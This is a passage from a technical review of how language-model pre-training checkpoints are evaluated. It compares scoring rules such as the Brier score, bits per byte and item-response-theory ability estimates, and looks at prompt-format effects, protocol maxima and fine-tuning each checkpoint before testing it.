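The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and a target of 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score had been falling before that, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement is not progress on the task. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, a model that always puts 100% on option A gets a Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 are better than guessing. The Brier score fell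 below that level only once the loss had passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects the LaMDA result. They suppose that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks shown, and much of the smooth improvement came from smaller models becoming less confidently wrong.

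This reply is strong evidence that some abilities start to improve late, but weaker evidence that they appear suddenly. Du and colleagues describe gradual improvement after the threshold, and their definition of emergence requires only that an ability be absent at a higher loss and present at a lower one. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed sharp jumps, so both papers can be right. Du and colleagues also used continuous scores only for the two exam benchmarks, and scored GSM8K by exact match.

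Two other studies provide better evidence of sudden change. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on letter-format MMLU and its continuous score both jumped at about 800 billion tokens. Baherwani and colleagues found jumps in Pythia models that also appeared in a continuous measure, the probability of the correct token.

Zhao and colleagues tested a continuous version of exact match on small models trained to add numbers. They used the largest loss on any token of the answer, because a single wrong token makes the answer fail exact match. Models trained with different seeds still fell into separate groups, so the right-or-wrong threshold could not be the only cause of the grouping. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, such as the length of the words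 a model produces and the variety of its vocabulary. These breaks may well reflect a change in the model, but they are far from showing that it acquired a particular skill.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) presents both the metric argument and the loss-threshold reply, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump remains when the metric, prompt or selection of items changes, and whether a mechanism inside the model also changes. On present evidence, scoring rules can produce or exaggerate many jumps but do not explain all of them.

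A jump in accuracy that comes only from the scoring rule can still matter in practice. If a ten-token answer must be exactly right, an increase in the per-token probability p from 50% to 60% helps little, but an increase from 80% to 90% helps a lot. Accuracy is the better measure of usefulness here, while p is better for detecting progress early.

### Replacing accuracy with bits per byte

Heineman and colleagues compared each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte on the reference answer. For GSM8K, bits per byte measures how much probability the model assigns to a written solution, while the usual score checks the solution the model generates. The signal-to-noise ratios below are for models with 1 billion weights, and decision accuracy again shows how well 150-million-weight models predict the ranking of these larger models.

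| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score (%) | Decision accuracy, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7 | 65.7 |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7 | 75.0 |
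| DROP | 11.5 | 9.9 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 3.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 | 55.0 |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks tested, and the error in extrapolating to a 13-billion-parameter model fell on 73.3% of them. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where small models almost never produce a correct answer. Two models that both fail a problem get the same accuracy score on it, but one may give the correct solution a much higher probability.

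Decision accuracy did not always improve with the signal-to-noise ratio. On CommonsenseQA, the ratio rose almost eightfold while decision accuracy fell by 3 points, and on WinoGrande the ratio fell while decision accuracy rose by 25 points.

A more serious limitation is that decision accuracy, as the paper defines it, applies the same score to the small and the large models. The 76.7% for GSM8K therefore measures how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. It does not show that the text collection with the better bits per byte will produce a model that solves more problems.

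*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) also uses bits per byte on HellaSwag, alongside validation loss, to compare recipes for training repeatedly on the same text. The recipe designed for repetition improved both measures at all three model sizes.

### Continuous scores are not always steadier

Madaan and colleagues compared accuracy with continuous scores across the checkpoints of their ten 7-billion-weight runs. For multiple-choice questions they used a probability, and for generated answers they used the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer. They measured monotonicity with Kendall's τ:

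| Benchmark | Monotonicity, accuracy | Monotonicity, continuous score |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| HumanEval | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| SocialIQA | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AGIEval (entrance and professional exams) | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| GSM8K | 0.74 | 0.30 |

In the paper's table, the continuous score was more monotonic on seven of the ten benchmarks with both kinds of score, counting two formats of MMLU separately. It was equally monotonic on HellaSwag and less monotonic on AGIEval and GSM8K, although according to the caption it was more monotonic on every benchmark.

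The AGIEval difference is small, and the models scored only about 3 points above chance. The GSM8K result is harder to dismiss because accuracy rose fairly steadily to about 4%, while the likelihood of the reference answer did not improve consistently. Madaan and colleagues mention GSM8K as an exception but do not explain it.

The paper also describes the multiple-choice score inconsistently, as the probability of the *predicted* answer in the main text and of the *correct* answer in a figure caption. The probability of the predicted answer would measure the model's confidence, which can rise even when its answers are wrong.

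### Better likelihood without more correct answers

The likelihood of a correct option can rise while a wrong option remains more likely. Suppose a model gives the correct answer text a probability of 1% and a wrong answer 2%. If further training raises these to 2% and 4%, bits per byte improves, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. Du and colleagues cite an earlier study in which correct and incorrect options both became more probable during pre-training and diverged only near the end. For multiple-choice questions, the gap in likelihood between the correct option and the most likely wrong one is therefore more informative than the likelihood of the correct option alone.

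With long answers, a model can also improve by learning how people write solutions. Suppose that a reference solution has 95 tokens of ordinary wording and five numbers, again at four bytes per token:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per wording token | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Loss per number | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| Total loss | 110 bits | 67.5 bits |
| Bits per byte | 0.28 | 0.17 |
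| Probability of each correct number | 1 in 8 | 1 in 16 |

Bits per byte improves by more than a third, even though the model has become worse at predicting the numbers. This could easily happen when developers add textbook-style solutions to the training data late in pre-training.

Bits per byte can also miss a real improvement, because most problems have more than one good solution. A model may learn to write a correct program that looks nothing like the reference and get no credit for it. Bits per byte therefore works best as an early indicator. Once models solve a reasonable share of the problems, evaluators should check it against accuracy.

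### Estimating ability from difficulty and discrimination

Accuracy also gives every item equal weight, whether it is easy, hard or badly written. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, instead estimates a test-taker's underlying ability from which items they get right. Hofmann and colleagues applied it to pre-training checkpoints in a method they call Fluid Benchmarking.

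The method first needs information about each item. For every benchmark, Hofmann and colleagues took the results of 102 other language models on a public leaderboard and fitted a two-parameter logistic model:

P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. Discrimination determines how quickly that chance changes with ability. If ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 88% for an item with a = 2 but only 62% for one with a = 0.5. Strong models do little better than weak ones on an item with low discrimination, which may mean that its answer key is wrong or its wording is unclear.

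Next, with the item values fixed, the program looks for the ability that makes a checkpoint's answers most probable. Let Pⱼ be the formula's probability of a right answer on item j. The likelihood of a set of answers is the product of Pⱼ for every right answer and 1 − Pⱼ for every wrong one. Hofmann and colleagues also include a prior, which keeps the estimate from becoming infinite if a checkpoint gets everything right or wrong. Without the prior, the best estimate satisfies

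sum of aⱼ over the items answered correctly = sum of aⱼ × Pⱼ over all items

When all checkpoints answer the same items, their ranking by ability therefore depends only on the total discrimination of the items they get right. A correct answer to a hard item counts no more than a correct answer to an easy item with the same discrimination. Difficulty is useful when checkpoints answer different items, because it puts their results on a common scale.

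The last part of the method is choosing those items. An item's Fisher information measures how much it contributes to the precision of the ability estimate:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item provides the most information about a checkpoint's ability when the checkpoint has an even chance of getting it right. An item with a 95% chance of a right answer provides only about a fifth as much, because the result is nearly certain in advance. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 ÷ √(total information). Fifty items with discrimination a = 2 and an even chance of success give a standard error of 0.14. The same precision would require about 263 items with the same discrimination and a 95% chance of success.

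Every test starts with the same item. After each answer, the program updates the ability estimate and selects the unused item that gives the most information at that level. A right answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one. The test ends after a set number of items or when the standard error of the estimate is small enough. Under the standard-error rule, testing one OLMo model on HellaSwag took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

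### Results of Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models with 2.8 to 65 billion weights from the Pythia, Amber, OLMo and K2 series. They used 61 to 94 checkpoints per model and six benchmarks, which gave 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark. To separate the effect of the ability estimate from that of the item selection, they also estimated ability from randomly chosen items. The table gives averages over all models and benchmarks. Lower total variation and higher monotonicity are better.

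| Items per benchmark | Score | Total variation | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | Accuracy | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| 100 random | Ability | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| 100 selected | Ability | 6.1 | 0.85 |
| 500 random | Accuracy | 10.2 | 0.79 |
| 500 random | Ability | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| 500 selected | Ability | 4.9 | 0.88 |
| Full benchmark | Accuracy | 23.8 | 0.85 |

Most of the fall in total variation came from selecting the items. Estimating ability from randomly chosen items did little to reduce it, and with 500 such items total variation was slightly higher than for accuracy. The ability estimate helped more with predicting how a model would rank on a different benchmark of the same skill.

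The total variation for the full benchmark looks suspicious because it is more than twice the figure for 500 random items, and more items should mean less noise. A few trajectories with almost no net change could be inflating the average. Monotonicity does not have this problem, and it was only slightly higher for 500 selected items than for the full benchmark (0.88 against 0.85). Fifty selected items reached 0.86, so the main benefit of selecting items is that a much smaller test gives an equally regular trajectory.

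Fluid Benchmarking also selected fewer questions with known labelling errors, averaging 0.01 per 100-item MMLU test, compared with 0.75 for random selection. However, neighbouring checkpoints may answer different questions, so evaluators cannot count flips across the whole test.

### Why an earlier attempt failed

Madaan and colleagues had earlier written of the "false promise" of item response theory for language models. They tested tinyBenchmarks, a method that uses item response theory to choose 100 representative items per benchmark and estimate the score on the full set. Both versions of the method made scores vary more between seeds and rise less regularly. The simpler version gave these results:

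| Benchmark | Seed standard deviation, all items (points) | Seed standard deviation, 100 items (points) | Monotonicity, all items | Monotonicity, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 2.06 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 1.16 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to item selection. TinyBenchmarks uses the same 100 items for every checkpoint, and many of them may be far too easy or too hard for a given checkpoint. Fluid Benchmarking instead chooses items to suit each checkpoint. Their results with random items support this explanation.

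Madaan and colleagues compared 100 items with the full benchmark, whereas Hofmann and colleagues mostly compared tests of equal length. If a new seed affected each item independently, cutting HellaSwag from 10,042 items to 100 would raise the seed standard deviation from 0.21 to about 2.1 points, close to the measured 2.06. On ARC-Challenge and GSM8K, the same calculation predicts 2.7 and 1.5 points, more than the simpler version produced. The shorter test can therefore explain the extra variation without any fault in item response theory.

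In Hofmann and colleagues' comparison at 100 items, tinyBenchmarks had higher total variation than random items (30.5 against 19.8) but slightly better monotonicity (0.69 against 0.64). They did not measure variation between seeds, so their results show that Fluid Benchmarking can make one run's trajectory more regular, but not that it makes comparisons between training recipes more reliable.

### Whether equal gains in ability are equal

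Raising a model's ability θ by 1 multiplies its odds of answering an item correctly by e^a, whatever its starting ability, but the gain in accuracy depends on where it starts. For an item with a = 1, a model two units below the item's difficulty has a 12% chance of answering correctly, and successive one-unit gains in ability raise this to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%.

But the equal spacing comes from the formula, not from the answers. Replacing θ with e^θ as the measure of ability, and changing the difficulties to match, leaves the probability of every answer exactly the same. Going from 0 to 1 is the same gain as going from 2 to 3 on the original scale, but on the new scale the first gain is 1.7 units and the second is 12.7. Both scales put the checkpoints in the same order and fit any set of results equally well, so a claim that a language model learned twice as much in one half of training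 as in the other depends on the choice of scale.

The scale is also less precise at the top. Items that none of the 102 fitted models solved all have effectively the same maximum difficulty, although some may be much harder than others, so the method cannot separate them by difficulty when a new model starts to solve them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the item values regularly with results from newer models. They fitted each benchmark separately, so a one-unit gain on HellaSwag is not comparable with a one-unit gain on MMLU.

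Item values estimated on finished models may not hold for checkpoints either. Madaan and colleagues found that items that discriminated well among weaker models often did not among stronger ones. Some items that every weak model got wrong were informative only for strong models. A half-trained model may also tend to answer different questions correctly than a finished model of similar accuracy.

An ability scale shared across benchmarks can hide a decline. Amber's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell during pre-training. But when Hofmann and colleagues fitted one scale to all six benchmarks, Amber's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the method gave most weight to items that followed the general trend. They therefore switched to a separate scale for each benchmark. The same risk remains within a single benchmark, because items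 are weighted by discrimination, which measures how well an item agrees with the usual ranking of models. If a training recipe improves a model in an unusual way, the items that show the improvement may get the least weight.

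## Testing the same checkpoint with different prompts

Whichever scoring rule evaluators use, they first have to choose a prompt, and a checkpoint can do much better with one prompt than with another. Leaving noise aside, the score at checkpoint t with prompt p is

score(p, t) = ability(t) + effect(p, t)

The effect is usually negative, because few prompts bring out everything a model can do. Subtracting an earlier score from a later one gives

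change score = change in ability + change in the prompt's effect

If a prompt costs the model 10 points at both checkpoints, the cost cancels out of the change score. If the cost changes during training, it does not. In this invented example, two prompts show opposite trends:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| Effect of the letter-format prompt | −20 | −8 | +12 |
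| Effect of the cloze-format prompt | −5 | −12 | −7 |
| Score in letter format | 30 | 46 | +16 |
| Score in cloze format | 45 | 42 | −3 |

Evaluators see only the two rows of scores. Subtracting one change from the other gives 19 points, which is how far the two prompt effects moved relative to each other. Statisticians call this an interaction between prompt and checkpoint. Evaluators can measure it because ability cancels out in the subtraction, but they cannot tell from the scores how much of the 16-point gain comes from ability. The scores would be the same if the later ability were 59 and both later prompt effects were 5 points lower.

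### MMLU in letter and cloze format

Madaan and colleagues found a large interaction of this kind when they tested their ten 7-billion-parameter runs on MMLU in both formats, using the same questions and checkpoints. In letter format, the solved examples in the prompt listed all the options, while in cloze format they gave only the text of the right answer.

| | Letter format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
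| Mean score after 210 billion tokens (%) | 25.9 | 37.5 |
| Seed standard deviation (points) | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Monotonicity (Kendall's τ) | 0.09 | 0.95 |

The later of two checkpoints scored higher in about 97% of pairs in cloze format, but in about 55% in letter format. Anyone who had used only letter format would have concluded that the models were learning nothing MMLU could measure. A more sensitive, continuous score based on the probabilities of the options did not help, as its monotonicity in letter format was only 0.15.

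Letter-format scores eventually overtake cloze scores. In the 13-billion-parameter run, the jump at about 800 billion tokens raised the letter-format score above the cloze score, and it stayed higher. The finished 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scores 78.7% in letter format and 60.6% in cloze format.

Madaan and colleagues recommend cloze format for comparing training recipes early on, partly because scores in cloze and letter formats have a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models. That correlation is weaker support than it seems, because the models ranged from 0.5 to 236 billion weights, and almost any two tests of knowledge would agree on which models are strong over such a wide range. A developer choosing between data mixtures has the harder task of judging whether a one-point lead in cloze format after 210 billion tokens predicts a lead in letter format much later.

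A 2025 competition on evaluating models early in training also used cloze-format MMLU as its baseline. According to *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, the cloze format produced informative learning curves where the standard multiple-choice format did not. Participants received checkpoints of six models and had to design science tests that produce steadily rising scores early in training and rank the finished models consistently.

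### Learning to answer with a letter

To answer in letter format, a model has to work out which option is right and then produce its letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls the second skill symbol binding. The paper measures it by checking whether a model keeps choosing the same option when the order of the options changes, so a model can be good at symbol binding and still get most questions wrong. Training on program code may improve symbol binding, because code contains many lists and dictionaries in which a symbol stands for a value.

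*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests symbol binding with a task that requires almost no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Every model in the study could write the colour itself with 100% accuracy, so a wrong letter indicates that the model has trouble with the format. The right answer appears in each of the four positions in turn, so a model that always chooses the same letter scores 25%.

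A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's accuracy on this test rose from near chance to nearly 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. Some of the checkpoints that did well on it still performed poorly on harder benchmarks.

A simple formula shows what this could do to a benchmark score. Suppose that a model finds the right letter for its chosen option on a share b of four-option questions and picks a letter at random on the rest. If a is the accuracy it would have with perfect symbol binding, then

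letter-format accuracy = 25% + b × (a − 25%)

If a is 45%, the score is 25% when b is 0, 35% when b is 0.5, and 45% when b is 1. If b rises from 0 to 1 within 20,000 steps while a stays the same, the score rises by 20 percentage points even though the model has learned nothing new about the subject.

This is the most likely explanation for the jump in Madaan and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter run. The cloze score had been higher until then, so the model already had knowledge that it could not express with letters. The evidence is indirect, because Madaan and colleagues did not use the colour test on that run and the Olmo result comes from a single run. Symbol binding also doesn't explain why the letter score then overtook the cloze score. Part of that advantage probably comes from the letter format showing all the options together, which lets the model compare them.

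If symbol binding is a general skill, learning it should raise several letter-format benchmarks at about the same time. Wiegreffe and colleagues found some support for this in a fine-tuned version of the Olmo model. They ran the same question twice, with the right answer in a different position each time, then copied the model's internal state at one layer from one run into the other. Copying the state at layer 24 of 32 switched the model's answer to the other letter, both on the colour test and on HellaSwag. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also treats multiple-choice answering as a two-stage computation, and describes a hypothesis that models first find the answer's position and then look up the letter at that position.

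Other formats become usable at other times. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed a set of facts through one model's training, testing each fact in six ways:

| Way of asking | When the model could use it |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence, filling in a blank | Step 70,000 |
| Open question | Step 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | Step 99,000 |
| Multiple choice with a negated question | Step 868,000 |
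| Verifying a statement | Only at the final, long-context stage |

The model could complete sentences about these facts long before it could verify statements about them, which it could do only at the very end of pre-training. Testing only verification would therefore suggest that the model learned the facts much later than sentence completion does.

The study also makes it harder to separate knowledge from format. When the model could already retrieve a fact in some other way, it could also retrieve it through multiple choice by the expected step in 72.3% of cases, but through sentence completion in only 31.9%. The model therefore often could not produce a fact in a format it could already use for other facts. Lucky guesses may have raised the multiple-choice figure. Even so, "ability" in the formula at the start of this section is a simplification, because a model can know a fact for one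 purpose and not for another.

### Why one format does not suit every benchmark

A developer might decide to use cloze format early in training and letter format once a model has learned to use letters. That would work badly on some benchmarks. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 released models on eight benchmarks in both formats, without solved examples in the prompt. These are six of the average scores:

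| Benchmark | Letter format (%) | Cloze format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |

Switching HellaSwag from cloze to letter format would cut the average score by half. Lee and colleagues point out that many exam questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make sense only when the options are shown. HellaSwag's task is close to the pre-training task.

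Including up to ten solved examples in the prompt helped most in the less suitable format, but usually did not eliminate the difference between formats. Because the number of examples can change the size of this difference, evaluators should use the same number at every checkpoint.

Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to choose the format for each question, and reported substantial gains in accuracy. These gains need checking because the paper lists "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. If this means the correct answer, the classifier could learn to choose letter format whenever the correct letter is one that models tend to pick, which would raise the score for reasons unrelated to the question.

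### Taking the highest score over several protocols

Another response is to test each model in several ways and keep the best result. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard for comparing small models, which need cloze format, with larger ones that can answer by letter. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows this standard by testing each model in both formats and reporting the higher score. A curve of these scores across checkpoints would bend where letter format overtakes cloze format, even if the model were learning at a constant rate.

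*No Second Run* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI, applies the same idea to the checkpoints of 801-30B, a model with 30 billion weights. The team defines a protocol by four choices: whether to score probabilities or generated text, how many solved examples to include, what form the final answer should take, and how to match it with the reference. On HumanEval, they compared protocols in which the model

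- continues a function from its first line and description, after three solved examples
- receives an instruction, with the first line of the function already filled in, after three examples or none
- receives an instruction and writes the whole function, after three examples or none.

The ranking of these protocols changed during pre-training, so two developers with different protocols could disagree about which of two checkpoints was better. The team addresses this by taking the highest score across protocols at each checkpoint as a more complete measure of what the model can do.

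Taking the maximum reduces underestimation. In the example at the start of this section, the higher of the two scores is always closer to the model's ability than the lower one. But the higher score rises by only 1 point, from 45 to 46, when the true gain is 4. Taking the maximum therefore gives a better estimate of each checkpoint's ability, but not necessarily of the change between checkpoints.

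Picking the best of several protocols also adds the same upward bias as picking the best of several checkpoints. For five equally good protocols whose noise is independent with standard deviation s, the bias averages 1.16s. Noise that all the protocols share, such as when the benchmark happens to contain easy questions, does not contribute to this bias.

The bias would cancel out of a change score if it stayed the same, but it grows as the protocols' true scores get closer together. With two protocols, the bias is 0.56s when their true scores are equal and 0.05s when they are two standard deviations apart. Suppose s is 2 points, or about three of HumanEval's 164 problems. At an early checkpoint, one protocol has a true score of 40% and the other four are far behind, so the maximum is about 40% on average. At a later checkpoint, all five have a true score of 40%, and the maximum is 42.3% on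 average. The maximum has risen by about 2.3 points although the best protocol has not improved.

Averaging over many benchmarks removes most of the noise but not the bias, which is positive on every benchmark, so the bias becomes larger relative to the noise. *No Second Run* gives no error estimates for the maximum, so it is unclear how much of the measured improvement comes from this bias. As with checkpoints, evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing a protocol on half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half. They can also plot every protocol separately, which shows when the order changes.

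Models are also hard to compare if only some of them are scored by their maximum. In its main comparison of base models, the 801-30B team used the highest score over several prompts and protocols for Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which was especially sensitive to the prompt, but used default settings for the other six models. Gemma still came last, so the advantage did not affect the ranking.

### Rewording every question

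Prompts can also differ in how they word the question itself. In October 2026, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, proposed measuring the accessibility of each question, which they estimate as

accessibility = rewordings answered correctly ÷ rewordings tested

One language model reworded the questions, and two others checked that the meaning had not changed. Human annotators agreed with the result on about 97% to 98% of a sample. Most benchmarks had a median of seven to ten wordings per question.

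The distribution of accessibility over a benchmark's questions, which the researchers call an accessibility profile, can change while the average stays the same. Suppose that an earlier checkpoint answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none, while a later one answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. Both would score about 50% on an ordinary benchmark. The chance of at least one success in k randomly chosen wordings follows the pass@k formula, with accessibility as the success rate. The chance of succeeding in all of them is the accessibility raised to the power k. With five wordings, averaged over all questions:

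| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average accessibility | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in five wordings | 50% | 97% |
| Success in all five wordings | 50% | 3% |

The later checkpoint would be better for a programmer who can test each answer and try again, but much worse for someone who has to rely on the first answer.

Faghih and colleagues studied changes in model size, prompting and reasoning mode, not pre-training checkpoints. They compared six sizes of Qwen3 with and without thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. On MMLU, turning on thinking mode lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points on average, but 25% of the questions became more accessible and 32% less accessible. The share of questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. For Qwen3-8B, this share fell by 4.4 points even though accuracy rose by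 6.2.

Some of the changes on individual questions may be noise. Although the models always chose the most probable token, repeating a run with the same wording still changed whether the answer was correct in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, because the software does not reproduce every calculation exactly. If each of eight wordings had an independent 2% chance of a different result, about 15% of questions would show at least one changed result even if the model stayed the same. The real figure is probably lower, since such changes tend to affect the same unstable questions. Noise is less likely to explain the 10.9-point fall in the reliable share, because similar noise before and after the change would leave that share about the same.

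The method need not take more prompts than an ordinary test. On all but the smallest benchmark, testing two wordings of half the questions measured average accessibility about as precisely as an ordinary test measures accuracy. A comparison of pre-training checkpoints would have to use the same wordings for every checkpoint, because new ones would add another source of variation.

### Solved examples and answer extraction

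Solved examples in a prompt affect the form of a model's answer as well as which answer it ranks highest. Wiegreffe and colleagues' fine-tuned Olmo model put nearly all its probability on the letter it chose when the prompt had three examples, but not when it had none. Its accuracy, measured by comparing only the four letters' probabilities, was similar in both cases. If the model had to generate its answer without examples, it might produce something other than a letter and get no credit, even when it gave the right letter the highest probability of the four.

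When models write freely, a program also has to find the answer in the text. If it can do so for only some of the responses and counts the others as wrong, then

score = share of readable responses × accuracy on those responses

If the share of readable responses grows from 60% to 90% during training and accuracy on those responses stays at 50%, the score rises from 30% to 45% only because more responses are readable.

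Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, used a more forgiving procedure to score multiple-choice and true/false questions. A program looked for a final answer, and language models judged the response if the program found none or several that conflicted. For open-ended and fill-in-the-blank questions, three language models voted on whether the answer was correct. The automatic scores agreed with human judgements on about 95% of 200 responses. A constant error rate of 5% would have little effect on a trajectory, but the rate may differ for early checkpoints because they write messier text than finished models, so evaluators would need to check the procedure on both early and late checkpoints.

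The evidence is mixed on whether models become less sensitive to prompts as they improve. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites results for the Llama-2-chat family in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 13.3 points at 7 billion weights to 15.6 at 70 billion, while the average score also rose. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that sensitivity to formatting persists in larger models, with more solved examples in the prompt, and after instruction tuning. In contrast, *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) cites work that links larger size and fine-tuning with lower sensitivity. It also notes that some apparent sensitivity comes from the evaluation procedure, and that most studies compare different models, so they don't measure how training changes one model's sensitivity.

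### Practice on test-style data

Late in pre-training, developers often add text that resembles benchmark questions. For 801-30B, question-and-answer data made up 10% of the mixture in the later parts of the main stage and 32% in the next stage, which lasted about 100 billion tokens. Even if this data contains no test questions, it can make a model better at the format of a test, so part of a late gain may come from the model's score depending less on the prompt.

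Test-style training data can visibly affect a model's responses to ordinary requests. When someone asked one of the 801-30B team's pilot models for a dinner recommendation, it instead wrote a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense and began to solve it. The team traced this behaviour to poorly filtered synthetic questions in a public data collection.

The multi-format study by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of what such practice teaches. They rewrote the same questions as multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, then fine-tuned models on different combinations. Training only on multiple-choice versions mainly raised multiple-choice accuracy and left the share of questions solved in all four formats largely unchanged. Training on all four formats raised that share from 12.1% to 19.6% for GLM4-9B. The effect may be smaller in late pre-training,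 where the data is usually more varied than in fine-tuning.

Testing checkpoints in several formats before and after a change in the training data would help to separate gains in knowledge from gains due to practice with a format. If only multiple-choice scores rise, practice with that format is a likely cause. If scores on open questions also rise, the model has probably learned something more general, unless the new data also contains many open questions. A gain from practice is still useful to anyone using the model for multiple-choice questions, but it should not count as new knowledge.

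### What a fixed protocol controls

With a fixed protocol, evaluators use the same prompt, solved examples, option order, decoding settings and extraction rule at every checkpoint, so a difference between two scores cannot come from a change in any of these. But the way the model responds to the prompt can still change. In Madaan and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter run, the letter-format prompt was the same before and after the jump at 800 billion tokens.

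*EvalSafetyGap* treats a fixed format as a choice that evaluators should test. It recommends publishing the exact template, the decoding settings, the rule for ordering items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores. If the ranking of models reverses under another reasonable protocol, evaluators should report that the result depends on the protocol. The same advice applies when comparing checkpoints from one training run.

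For multiple-choice benchmarks, one option is to plot letter-format and cloze-format scores separately and add the colour test as a control. If letter-format MMLU and the colour test jump at the same time while cloze-format MMLU rises smoothly, the model has probably learned to answer with letters. If colour-test accuracy has been close to 100% for some time, a new rise in letter-format MMLU needs another explanation.

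## Fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it

A checkpoint can score poorly on a test because the answer format is unfamiliar, even when it has the capability being tested. Researchers can train every checkpoint to answer in the required format instead of looking for a better prompt. They copy each checkpoint, give every copy the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and compare the tuned copies. Pre-training continues from the original weights, so the fine-tuning affects only the measurement.

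A checkpoint's untuned score measures how well it does on a test without fine-tuning, and its tuned score measures how well it does after fine-tuning on a particular set of examples. Suppose an earlier checkpoint scores 30% untuned and 50% tuned, and a later one scores 30% and 55%. The later checkpoint is the better starting point for this fine-tuning. It may have had more of the tested ability before fine-tuning, or it may have gained more from the same examples.

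### Two plateaus in the 801-30B run

*No Second Run* reports the most detailed use of this method, on 23 checkpoints of the 801-30B model. The team's fine-tuning set has 6.33 billion tokens. Mathematics, science and code each make up just under a third, and the other 5% trains instruction following. The team fine-tuned checkpoints from the first stage of pre-training for two epochs and later ones for one, because early checkpoints are worse at following instructions. Fine-tuning all 23 checkpoints took about 228 billion tokens, or 2% of the length of the pre-training run.

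The team looked closely at two intervals in which the untuned average had stopped rising. These are six of the checkpoints:

| Step | Tokens (trillions) | Epochs of fine-tuning | Untuned average, 22 benchmarks (%) | Tuned average, 13 benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123,000 | 4.1 | 2 | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 159,000 | 5.3 | 2 | 61.41 | 66.22 |
| 210,000 | 7.0 | 2 | 60.76 | 66.83 |
| 243,000 | 8.1 | 1 | 64.59 | 70.54 |
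| 285,000 | 9.5 | 1 | 65.22 | 72.01 |
| 345,000 | 11.5 | 1 | 65.21 | 72.93 |

In the first interval, the tuned average rose by 1.49 points while the untuned average stayed near 61. In the second, the tuned average rose by 2.39 points while the untuned average stayed near 65. The learning rate and the planned data mixture were constant within each interval, so changes in them don't explain the increases. A developer with only the untuned scores might have stopped the run or changed the data unnecessarily.

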